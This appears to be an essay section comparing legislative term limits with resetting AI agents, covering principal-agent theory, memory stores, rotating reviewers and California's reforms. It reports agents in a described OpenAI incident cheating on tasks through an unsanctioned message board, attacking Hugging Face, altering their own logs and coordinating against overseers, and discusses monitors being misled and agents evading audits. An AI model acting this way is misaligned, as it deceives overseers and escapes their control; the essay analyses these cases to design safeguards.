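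Nobody appears to have published a comparison of term limits and agent resets, so this is an argument by analogy, though several writers have made related arguments.

### Related arguments from economics and imperial China

In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party acts for another, knows things the other doesn't, and may want something different. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue that this describes AI systems in which a supervisor agent assigns work to others. The workers' contexts contain information the supervisor hasn't seen, and nobody can reliably read a model's aims from its weights. The supervisor could ask for all the information, but it might not fit in the supervisor's context, and reading it all would defeat the purpose of delegating.

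Some researchers apply two standard terms from economics, moral hazard and adverse selection, to AI. Moral hazard is hidden action, such as a worker cutting corners after receiving a task. Adverse selection is hidden information, such as a model concealing its aims until people trust it enough to deploy it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) combines the same theory with the law of agency, and *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) uses it to analyse liability.

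Most of this work concerns a worker that knows more than its supervisor, whereas the argument from persistence concerns one that knows less. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) allows for either side to know things the other doesn't. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) examines a chain in which a client instructs a wealth manager, who instructs an AI system. The system lacks anything the manager leaves out unless someone asks for it or supplies it later. If the client mentions needing cash for a house next year and the manager doesn't record it, the system may recommend investments that the client can't sell in time, even though nobody wanted that result.

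Economists' results may not apply directly to AI. Carlier and Davidson note in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* that principal-agent models rarely consider agents more intelligent than their principals, and that small changes in the models' assumptions can change the results.

The closest comparison comes from Chinese history. Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that officials who controlled the flow of documents could govern while the emperor kept the formal right to decide. Under the Tang dynasty, court eunuchs who began as messengers came to choose which reports reached the emperor first. In 1380, under the Ming, the Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of prime minister to concentrate power in the throne. No emperor could handle all the paperwork that followed, so secretaries attached a proposed reply to each document. The emperor could reject a draft,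 but would then have to write another, and usually approved it. Niu expects AI systems that select documents and draft decisions to gain similar power over the people who sign them.

These emperors lost power because they had too much to read, not because someone kept replacing them. If overload alone can shift power, letting agents keep their memories won't prevent it. Niu also compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found fewer publicly recorded AI failures in those with more capable and more digitised states. Those states may have hidden their failures, or they may have prevented or fixed more of them.

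### Four candidates for control

An orchestrator, a memory store, a human operator and an outside supplier can all outlast a reset worker, but the premises fit them differently.

| What persists | What it may hold that a new worker lacks | How the worker could check | Whose aims it may serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The plan and every worker's report | Read the logs and the other workers' output, if it has access | The operator's, or aims the model acquired in training |
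| Memory store | Whatever people or earlier agents wrote down | Compare an entry with the log, or repeat the test behind it | Those of whoever wrote or selected the entries |
| Human operator | The reasons for the project and promises made to others | Ask the operator or read old instructions | The operator's own, which may be the authorised ones |
| Outside supplier of data or tools | How it produces its results and what it leaves out | Compare with another supplier | The supplier's, such as selling more |

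### The history a worker can't look up elsewhere

How much a worker needs the lost knowledge depends on the instruction. If an orchestrator tells a new worker to delete every test, the worker can recognise from its training that this is probably a bad idea. But a new worker told to email a customer can't tell from its training that the customer asked the company last week not to contact them again.

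In *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, DeChant (2025) points out that an agent's history is unusually easy to withhold from it. An agent with internet access can find almost any public fact, but the record of its past actions may exist only where its operator keeps it. DeChant sees this as a way for people to control agents. An orchestrator that decides which parts of the record each worker sees would have the same advantage.

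A reset can also destroy knowledge without giving anyone else an advantage. If a worker leaves something out of its report and no log records it, the next worker has less information than the last one had, but the orchestrator has no more than before.

An outside supplier keeps its knowledge whether or not anyone resets the workers. But a long-running worker might notice that the supplier's prices are always several hours old, while each new worker would have to discover this again.

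### Can the worker check?

The checking premise is weaker for AI agents than for legislators. A new legislator can't search a lobbyist's memory, but an agent can read a long record in seconds, and people can inspect the same record. With good logs, an agent that started a minute ago could have read more about a project's history than a legislator learns about a committee in a full term.

But the worker needs access to the log and a reason to open it, and the log may be too long to read at once. If ten workers produce 300,000 tokens each, the log is fifteen times the size of a 200,000-token context. The worker can search the log, but then the search tool determines which passages the worker reads. Niu warns that such tools often pass on only the few documents that most closely match the query, so the user can't see what was left out. In the billing example, a search for "refund tests" might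 find the two notes that call the tests unreliable but miss the server error that explains why.

The record may also be false. METR found that some agents in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI had altered parts of the logs of their own actions. The cases it found were small tests, but more careful alterations would have been harder to detect.

Outside suppliers are the hardest to check because their records are on their own computers. *New development principal–agent issues when governments embrace AI* identifies contracts with private AI firms as one of three points where a government can lose track of what it has delegated. A worker can compare two suppliers, but comparing them doesn't help if both bought their data from the same source.

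### Can something without aims gain control?

A memory store has no goals, so its influence on agents becomes control only if someone shapes its entries. If the store contains an outdated address, agents will send letters to the wrong place. The entry changed their decision, but no one wanted this outcome, so it is an error and not a transfer of control. By contrast, a software vendor whose agent can write to the store could add a note that a rival's product is insecure, and later workers might avoid that product without knowing why.

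Whoever determines a store's contents therefore controls it. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways to decide which notes agents should share. A system can keep everything, apply principles that people wrote, keep whatever improves a measured score, or ask a person to approve each note. In the system they studied, a file of automatically saved notes contained three false entries until an audit found them. Nothing suggests that anyone benefited from these entries, so they illustrate persistent error better than a loss of control.

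The writer's power also depends on how agents treat the note. *Always-On Agents* (2026) distinguishes stored evidence and preferences from policies and commitments that a system can carry out. "This customer replied to an email" is evidence, while "always email this customer" is a policy. An agent that treats evidence as a policy may give the writer more influence than they intended.

An AI system can also serve someone else's interests without having intentions. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) calls one form of this adversarial delegation. A shopping assistant uses a person's private information to infer wealth and recommends more expensive products to people who seem richer:

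average recommended price for wealthy users > average recommended price for other users

Wealthier people may want better products, so a price gap alone doesn't prove that the assistant is working against them. The evidence is clearer if the gap remains when users have told the assistant not to consider what they can afford. Sellers then gain even if nobody designed the assistant to favour them.

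Orchestrators can have aims in a stronger sense. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (February 2026) said that most current agents arguably had no hidden agenda, but predicted that this would change as agents began to act for different people and organisations. In July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board, many of them to find ways to cheat on their tasks. One became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments. Nine of the 30 agents METR sampled had received work that traced back to the coordinator.

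This incident shows that a coordinating agent can direct others against the wishes of the people in charge, but it doesn't fit the argument from persistence well. Over 90 percent of the agents active on the board joined the attack on Hugging Face. They knew it was outside their task but expected it to help them and their peers, so the coordinators didn't need to exploit the workers' ignorance. When an orchestrator and its workers share a model and an aim, people can lose control to the whole group, and giving the workers longer memories may not help.

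### Replacing the overseers or the overseen

Term limits replace overseers, because legislators set budgets, question agencies and decide what officials may do. Most worker agents carry out instructions while others check their work. Resetting them is more like replacing an agency's officials every two years while the legislators stay. We would expect that to strengthen the legislature, because officials could no longer wait for a troublesome committee chair to leave. By the same reasoning, resetting workers should usually strengthen whoever supervises them.

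This is a serious problem for the analogy, because it reverses the expected direction of the shift. It also means the reset may be intended to transfer power. Anderson, for example, resets his agents to keep them to his written policies. If the operator should be in charge, the aims don't differ and the argument fails.

Earlier writers on digital minds noticed this use of resets. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considers software copies of human minds that agree to be deleted after a limited time, before experience can change their values. Such copies could cooperate closely, which might help solve global problems but could also increase the risk that they override human values. An essay on the blog Cold Takes considers a virtual community whose creator programs it to return to an earlier state if, for example, a different religion becomes dominant.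 In both cases, the power comes from controlling the reset rather than from remembering more afterward.

An orchestrator can have this power too. Bernstein's *Short-Lived Agents* describes a system in which a worker takes one to three tasks and then exits, and the orchestrator decides whether to start another worker. Such an orchestrator could replace a worker that objected to an instruction, even if the worker knew everything the orchestrator knew.

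Whether power should pass to the operator depends on who holds the operator to account. Policy Gradients' *Conflict of Interest* warns that AI could give executive officials more reliable subordinates and so let them abuse their power undetected. Suppose an official makes ten small requests that are harmless separately but together amount to spying on a rival. A human assistant who handles all ten may notice the pattern and refuse, but ten newly reset agents would each see only one request.

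Some agents do have a role like the legislator's. A monitoring agent that checks other agents' work and starts afresh with each case may approve a small increase in another agent's access without knowing that it approved nine other increases in earlier sessions. Human reviewers who rotate can make the same mistake. A term-limited legislature is therefore more like a rotating reviewer or a forgetful monitor overseeing a long-running agent system than like a reset worker.

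Even this match is imperfect, because new legislators differ from one another while new sessions of a monitor share the same weights. Legislators have different careers, parties and districts, so one who used to run a hospital may notice a flaw in a health bill that the others miss. If an agent finds an explanation that misleads one session of a monitor, it can probably use it on the next. But an operator can test a monitor on thousands of cases before relying on it, which no state can do with its next legislature.

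Shared weights can also bring back behaviour that a reset was supposed to remove. On July 6, OpenAI replaced the storage its agents had used for an earlier message board, which erased the messages. The agents in the next experiments started late on July 7, and within a day some had found a way to communicate. The agent that later set up the main board didn't know about the other boards. Similar tasks and what the model had learned in training seem to have been enough to bring the behaviour back.

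### Three thought experiments

Suppose an orchestrator starts sending fewer changes to the security reviewer because reviews slow the project down. The operator resets the orchestrator along with the workers. If the habit existed only in the old context, it disappears. If the orchestrator had written in the plan that small changes don't need a review, its replacement will read this and continue the habit. If training made the model favour speed, the new orchestrator may develop the same habit without reading anything. Resetting the orchestrator therefore helps only if the problem was in its context.

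The message board offers some evidence on both sides. An early coordinator gave its notes to a new agent with the same task and a larger budget, which allowed the work to continue beyond one agent's context, and this successor organised much bigger projects. But the attack on Hugging Face lost momentum after its main coordinators stopped running, even though their messages were still on the board. This suggests that stored messages could not fully replace active coordinators. However, the attack may also have slowed because many other agents stopped at the same time, or because it hadn't produced the information the agents wanted.

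Now suppose that agents can read the memory store but can't write to it. DeChant recommends that agents not be able to edit their memories, partly because an agent that reports on its own performance could improve the record instead of the work. This restriction would also have stopped the billing worker from leaving its misleading note. But a later worker that found a false entry couldn't correct it, and useful lessons would disappear with each reset unless someone else recorded them.

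An operator who writes every entry controls the store, but may lose that control if agents propose the entries and the operator only approves them. Ten workers that each propose one note an hour produce 240 notes a day, which take eight hours to check at two minutes each. A busy operator will probably start approving notes unread, and the agents that draft them will then determine what later agents learn, much as the Ming secretaries determined the emperor's replies. Cuadros and colleagues list delays and the operator's own biases as weaknesses of human approval. Their system had only twelve event records, so it can't show how well approval works with hundreds of notes a day.

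In the third case, the human reviewers rotate and the agents keep their memory. A city uses a long-running agent system to process building permits and rates it on speed. A different official checks a sample of its decisions each month. The March reviewer insists on a flood report for every building near the river, but the April reviewer doesn't know this. If the system stops asking for the reports, it issues permits faster, and its summaries don't show that the reports are missing.

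All four premises hold here. The new reviewer lacks knowledge that the system has, sees only the system's summaries, and wants safe buildings as well as fast permits. A rating based on speed is enough to favour the change, even if the system doesn't intend any deception.

People in government describe similar situations without AI. In the Institute for Government's *When Trust Is Lost* (2026), the former UK minister Kitty Ussher recalls joining a civil service with "a very clear understanding of what its minister should do", whoever the minister was. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025) found that public bodies tend to rely on separate compliance units and occasional approvals instead of continuous supervision. This would leave gaps like the one between March and April. DeChant adds that an agent with a long memory could learn when audits happen and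 what they cover, then avoid them.

The states' experience supports this version of the argument better than the version about reset workers. Legislatures oversee the executive, and the best-supported effect of term limits is that the executive gains influence. However, agencies resemble agent systems more closely than governors do, because an agent system normally can't veto its reviewer's decisions.

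Keeping the same reviewer wouldn't reduce the amount of material to review. METR's investigation of the OpenAI incident took six days on site and covered about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which ran on a model that had also taken part in the incident. These agents made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts they were reading.

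Game theory gives some reason to think that reviewers who rotate can still keep control. Pei (2022), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, models a seller who deals with a new consumer in every period. Each consumer sees only how often the seller put in high effort in the last *K* periods, and thinks the seller might be someone who always does. Under the model's assumptions about costs and benefits, consumers can count on nearly the best possible outcome only if *K* is small enough.

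Longer memories can make consumers too forgiving. Suppose the seller makes little effort once every *K* periods, and consumers buy only if they think the chance of high effort is at least 80 percent. A consumer who sees one lapse in the last *K* periods, but not when it happened, puts the chance of another now at 1/*K*. If *K* is 2, that chance is 50 percent, so the consumer doesn't buy and the seller can't profit from the pattern. If *K* is 10, it is 10 percent, so the consumer buys and the seller can keep lapsing. A reviewer who sees a short, accurate record may therefore discipline a system better than one who sees a long record and excuses an occasional lapse.

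The result changes if the seller can tamper with the record. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei 2023), the seller can easily erase past actions, and consumers can't see how many are missing, so they become suspicious of short records, even good ones. A seller who expects to stay in business for long enough then earns, on average, little more than one whom nobody trusts, even if only a small share of sellers would ever cheat. So controlling the record may bring a long-lived system little benefit, but only if newcomers know that parts could be missing and can refuse to rely on the record. The April reviewer in the permit example doesn't suspect that the flood reports are missing. Even a suspicious reviewer would have little protection without the authority to stop the permits.

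## What reduces the shift of power, in legislatures and in agent systems

The permit reviewers would be harder to mislead if they stayed longer than a month, or if someone outside the system kept a list of what each had required. State legislatures have tried versions of both remedies, and California has also tried training its newcomers. Much more evidence exists on how long members stay after such reforms than on how well they check bills and agencies.

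### Longer service in one chamber

In 2004, Cain and Kousser proposed letting California's legislators spend their 14 permitted years in either chamber. They expected committee chairs to become more experienced, committees to stop more weak bills, and the legislature to bargain harder over the budget. Voters approved a similar change in June 2012. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 28* (2012), the change cut the total from 14 years to 12 but let members serve all 12 in one chamber. It applied only to members first elected after it passed.

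A lower cap can lengthen the average career if few members could reach the old one. Under the old law, the Assembly's 80 seats and six-year limit brought in about 13 newcomers a year, even if everyone stayed as long as possible. The Senate's 40 seats and eight-year limit had room for only five of them a year. If all senators came from the Assembly, the longest possible average career was therefore:

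120 seats ÷ 13.3 newcomers a year = 9 years

Under the new law it is 12.

The Assembly did become more stable. Its turnover fell from 50 percent in the 2012 election to 8 percent in 2018, a 30-year low, according to the Public Policy Institute of California's *New Term Limits Add Stability to the State Legislature* (2018). The average member then had almost five years' experience in the legislature, more than at any time since the original limits began forcing members out. In 2022, 37 of the 80 Assembly members had served more than six years, the chamber's old limit, according to the Mackinac Center, a Michigan research organisation.

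The fall in turnover exaggerates the lasting effect. PPIC's *California's Quietest Reform* (2014) noted that redistricting had pushed many members out in 2012. That made the starting point unusually high. The 2018 figure was unusually low because nobody under the new law could reach the limit before 2024. If the same number of members arrived at every two-year election and all stayed twelve years, 17 percent would leave each time, about twice the 2018 rate.

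The Senate's average experience fell from 18 years in 1995 to 6.5 after the 2018 election. Much of that drop happened because veterans elected before term limits left, but PPIC thought the average might never rise much again, since fewer senators would come from the Assembly. The Senate had been correcting the Assembly's bills, so the reform strengthened the Assembly partly by weakening the Senate.

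Members also have to use their longer service to screen bills and question agencies, and tenure figures don't measure whether they do. One long-serving member's success doesn't establish it either. The Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Highlights from the 2023 2024 California Legislative Session* (2025) gave its top Assembly score to Philip Ting, a member since 2012, who turned 61 of 168 bills into law. But Ting had also far outperformed expectations in the three previous sessions, and passing bills is different from stopping bad ones. Researchers could learn more by repeating Cain and Kousser's counts of stopped bills, budget changes and audits using data from 2021–22, when nearly half the Assembly had more than six years' experience.

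Michigan's change is too recent for such a test. By the Mackinac Center's count, its old three-term House limit had forced out 52 percent of the legislators elected since 1992. Gorchow (2023), in *New Beginning For Legislature Under Term Limits Changes*, found that the new law would bar only one representative from running in 2024. The House had 57 new members in January 2023 and, by the news site Bridge Michigan's count, just 12 first-time members among its 110 two years later. But those 57 have served less than four years so far, which the old law would also have allowed.

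Before the change, the Citizens Research Council of Michigan argued that the state's main problem was that its term limits were too short. Hills and colleagues found that a twelve-year total was the reform former legislators suggested most often. These are informed opinions about what longer service would do, and some come from people whose careers the limits had ended.

Allowing longer service is also hard, because voters have to approve it and supporters of strict limits oppose it. Dalrymple reported that U.S. Term Limits, a national campaign group, paid for the lawsuit that kept North Dakota's proposal off the ballot. Legislatures can adopt most of the other remedies without changing the limits.

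### Teaching newcomers

California's Assembly set up its training programme, the C.A.P.I.T.O.L. Institute, under Speaker Robert Hertzberg. It taught new members how to organise an office, follow the chamber's procedures and comply with ethics rules. Later sessions covered bill writing and the budget, but most members skipped them and asked experienced colleagues instead, though term limits had made such colleagues scarce.

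Cain and Kousser tested the programme by comparing Assembly members first elected in 1996, before it existed, with those first elected in 1998, who received the training. Members' "batting average", the share of their bills that became law, was about 40 percent for both classes. Democrats' average rose from 43 to 46 percent and Republicans' fell from 35 to 31 percent, but a Democratic governor had meanwhile replaced a Republican one. They therefore also counted all bills that passed both chambers, signed or not, and again found no improvement.

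In a sample of 136 bills that first-term members had passed in four sessions, the median length did fall, from 89.5 lines in 1997–98 to 59.5 in 1999–2000, although the later bills changed more sections of law. Cain and Kousser called such bills "cleaner" but could not say for certain that training had made the difference. The sample has only about 34 bills per session, and the 1999–2000 median was still higher than the medians for newcomers' bills in the two sessions before term limits, which were 35 and 53.5 lines.

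The first test measured success at passing bills, which left little room for improvement because untrained members had already done this about as successfully as their predecessors in the 1980s. Newcomers had more trouble overseeing agencies, which Cain and Kousser identified as a clear gap in the training. They recommended teaching oversight to staff in particular, who attended more willingly than members and could reduce the office's dependence on lobbyists. Even so, a new chair can't learn from a course in procedure which promises an agency broke five years ago.

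### Staff, leaders and the timing of departures

Nonpartisan staff may remember those promises if the legislature retains its staff. Cain and Kousser recommended restoring the Legislative Analyst's Office to its earlier size and giving it a larger role in the budget. Budget subcommittees had come to rely on the office less, and one veteran staff member complained that interest groups could put items on the agenda even though "no one has done the research that needs to be done".

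The closest thing to a test of this remedy had a discouraging result. California's Senate protected its committee consultants from new chairs, but its committees still stopped fewer bills after term limits. The experienced staff may have prevented a larger drop.

The Assembly kept some experienced staff in the offices of the Speaker and the majority party, where they monitored the less experienced people working for committees and members. This preserves knowledge inside the legislature, but party leaders control who can use it.

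Rules can protect earlier work when neither members nor staff stay. California's legislature used to "lock" budget items once subcommittees in both chambers had agreed on them, so that the final negotiators couldn't easily reopen them. Cain and Kousser recommended restoring the practice and giving subcommittee chairs seats in the final negotiations, but they did not test the effects. A lock would also protect the subcommittees' mistakes.

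Choosing leaders earlier in their careers could lengthen their time horizons. Under California's original limits, Speakers had less than two years to lead. A member who became Speaker after one two-year term would have had four years left, but only two years' experience. The twelve-year limit makes it easier to choose leaders early, since a member can spend four years learning and still have eight left to lead. This argument is based on reasoning about incentives and has no direct test behind it.

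The Assembly's committees show the risk of choosing chairs too early. EdSource (2015), a California education news outlet, found in February of that year that first-term members chaired four of six key committees on education and children's issues. They had taken the posts within days of joining the legislature. Under the new law they could serve up to twelve years, so they had good reason to learn the subject, but in the meantime agencies and lobbyists were dealing with beginners.

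Longer limits can also produce large waves of departures, because members who arrive together may reach the limit together. Many of California's class of 2012 reached it in 2024. Micheli (2024), in *2024 Departing Members*, expected about two dozen new Assembly members, or 30 percent of the chamber. More than half of the legislature had changed in four years, according to the California School Boards Association's article *New legislative session takes shape*. Michigan may face a similar wave in 2034, when its class of 2022 reaches the limit.

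A state could spread out these departures by drawing lots to give some members of a large class ten years and others twelve. Arkansas senators already draw lots for the length of their terms, although for a different purpose. Staggering would make a committee less likely to lose everyone who remembered its last dispute with an agency, but it would not make members more experienced on average.

California's education committees had that kind of partial continuity in 2025. The chair of the Senate Education Committee unexpectedly lost his seat in an election, and a newly elected senator replaced him. But the chairs of both chambers' education budget subcommittees stayed, so the legislature still had experienced people to question the governor's school budget. Staggered term limits could not have prevented the vacancy, because it came from an election defeat.

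### Safeguards for agents and their memories

Agent systems have counterparts to most of these remedies, with very uneven evidence.

| Safeguard | Legislative counterpart | Main support | What may persist as a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer sessions | Longer service | Operators' experience, with mixed results | A worker's knowledge and its drift from instructions |
| Briefings at start-up | Training | Tests, with gains on some tasks | The briefing writer's omissions |
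| Record kept by a neutral party | Nonpartisan staff | Practical use and one documented correction | The record keeper's choices |
| Staggered resets | Staggered departures | An idea based on the legislative case | Habits that older workers pass on |
| Resets that include the orchestrator | Limits on leaders | Ambiguous evidence from one incident | Instructions saved in the plan |
| Authorship marks on memories | Named authors of reports | One set of controlled tests | Notes that workers still trust too much |
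| Expiry dates on memories | Laws that lapse unless renewed | Vendor guidance | Newer copies of old errors |
| Write access separate from use | Auditors outside the agency | Recommendations and some practical use | The approver's influence |

Longer sessions have worked for some tasks and failed for others. Anthropic was able to drop resets when a newer model no longer ended its work too early, but Anderson's agents drifted from their rules within hours. Checkpoints, or saved copies of an agent's state, offer a compromise. Amazon Web Services' *Agent memory and state management* recommends saving one at the end of each stage, so that an interrupted task can resume from the last good state.

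An operator could also use a checkpoint to return a drifting agent to an earlier state without erasing all its memory, but someone would have to decide when the drift began. AWS also warns that repeating steps from a checkpoint can duplicate their effects unless developers make them safe to repeat. For example, a billing agent could pay the same refund twice.

A briefing helps if it contains what the worker can't learn elsewhere. In Anthropic's tests, linked notes helped agents answer questions about company documents but didn't clearly help where one document usually held the answer. California's training suggests a similar distinction. A model can probably run a software test without a briefing, but it needs one to find out that last week's failures came from a broken server.

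If the orchestrator writes that briefing, the worker may still need another source to check it against, such as a log that neither the orchestrator nor the workers can edit. Anthropic's system corrected the false note in *Pokémon* by comparing it with the original session log. That is only one case, and the correction would have failed if the agent had also been able to change the log, as some of OpenAI's agents did with records of their own actions.

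Readers of a log also need to know when something is missing. A separate program could number every entry in order, so that a jump from 412 to 415 would reveal two deletions. In Pei's model of erasable records, consumers couldn't see how many entries were gone. Numbering would show them how many, but it wouldn't reveal an event that nobody recorded. For technical failures, AWS similarly recommends that agents detect when their memory isn't working properly and tell users which abilities they have lost.

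Staggered resets preserve knowledge longer only when more than one worker has it. Suppose ten workers each run for ten hours between resets. If the operator resets them all at once, something they all learned at a random moment lasts five hours on average. If the operator resets one each hour, the most recently started worker will remember it for more than nine hours. But something only one worker noticed still lasts five hours on average, because staggering the resets doesn't make that worker run longer.

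The overlap also lets older agents pass on bad habits. If a coding agent and a reviewer have stopped checking each other's work properly and are reset an hour apart, the one still running can teach the habit to the other's replacement. Resetting both at once would prevent this.

A term-limited Speaker may leave too soon, while an orchestrator may stay too long, outlasting hundreds of workers. Resetting the orchestrator too would remove any bad habits that exist only in its context. The attack on Hugging Face slowed after its main coordinators stopped, which is weak evidence that resetting an orchestrator can help.

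An operator who doesn't want to lose the plan could start a second orchestrator that reads only the log and the original instructions. If the second orchestrator would send twenty changes to the security reviewer and the first sends five, a person should look into the difference. This comparison could reveal habits that have built up in the first orchestrator's context. It would miss a bias that both had acquired in training, and reading a long log twice would take a lot of compute.

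### Old notes and the people who can change them

AWS advises operators to keep temporary notes from one session separate from lasting knowledge, and to let checkpoints expire automatically. Otherwise a search may return "stale intermediate reasoning alongside stable domain facts". AWS offers this as guidance on building reliable systems and presents no test of how much it improves agents' decisions.

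Expiry dates would only partly solve the problem in the billing example. If untested notes expired after one round of work, the original claim that the refund tests were unreliable would disappear before the third generation. But a second-generation worker had repeated it in a new entry, which would expire later. A copied claim should therefore keep the expiry date of its source and name that source.

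The evidence on simple labels is mixed. In Argha's tests, a warning about where stored context came from reduced one kind of contamination, but it still occurred in a third of cases. In the test Bronsdon described, giving priority to the newest entry worked no better than keeping everything. Knowing a note's author or date can help a worker, but doesn't ensure it will judge the note correctly.

If workers could read the shared memory but not write to it, a worker could not turn its own guess into everyone's policy. DeChant recommends that agents not edit their memories, and Anthropic lets operators approve changes to a store before they take effect. To keep false entries from becoming permanent, workers could be allowed to mark an entry as disputed but not to delete it. A separate process could then compare the entry with the log and ask a person about important cases.

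Whoever runs that process gains influence over every later worker. If the orchestrator runs it, the safeguard gives more power to the part of the system it was supposed to check. A human approver may be more accountable, but only if there are few enough notes for that person to read.

Operators can test these safeguards before relying on them. AWS recommends causing failures in an agent system's memory to see whether backups work. An operator could similarly plant a harmless false note in a copy of the project and count how many workers act on it. Repeating the trial with authorship marks, expiry dates or restricted write access would show which helps most with that model and task.

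### Experience costs turnover

Every one of these remedies restores some of the persistence that term limits or resets were meant to remove. For a legislature with elections every two years, the trade-off is simple to calculate if members arrive evenly and each serves *L* years:

share replaced at each election = 2 ÷ *L*

average experience = *L* ÷ 2 years

If elections are held every two years and every member serves until the limit, a six-year limit means that a third of members leave at each election and the average member has three years' experience. With a twelve-year limit, a sixth leave and the average is six years. The share who leave multiplied by average experience is always one year, so doubling average experience halves turnover.

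A chamber without limits can partly avoid this trade-off. If half of its newcomers left after two years and half stayed for 22, it would still replace a sixth of its members at each election, but the average member would have about ten years' experience. However, the long-serving members whom voters wanted to remove would hold most of the seats.

Term limits remove a veteran legislator's knowledge of water policy along with their friendships with lobbyists. An agent system can separate knowledge from relationships to some extent, because an operator can erase an agent's context and still keep the log, the finished code and a list of customers' requests. What to keep depends on why the operator resets the agents. If the agents drift from their instructions, the operator can keep tested facts and discard earlier agents' interpretations of the rules. If two agents may be colluding, even an accurate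 handoff note could help their replacements continue the collusion, so the new pair should start from the original instructions and from records that neither of the old agents wrote.
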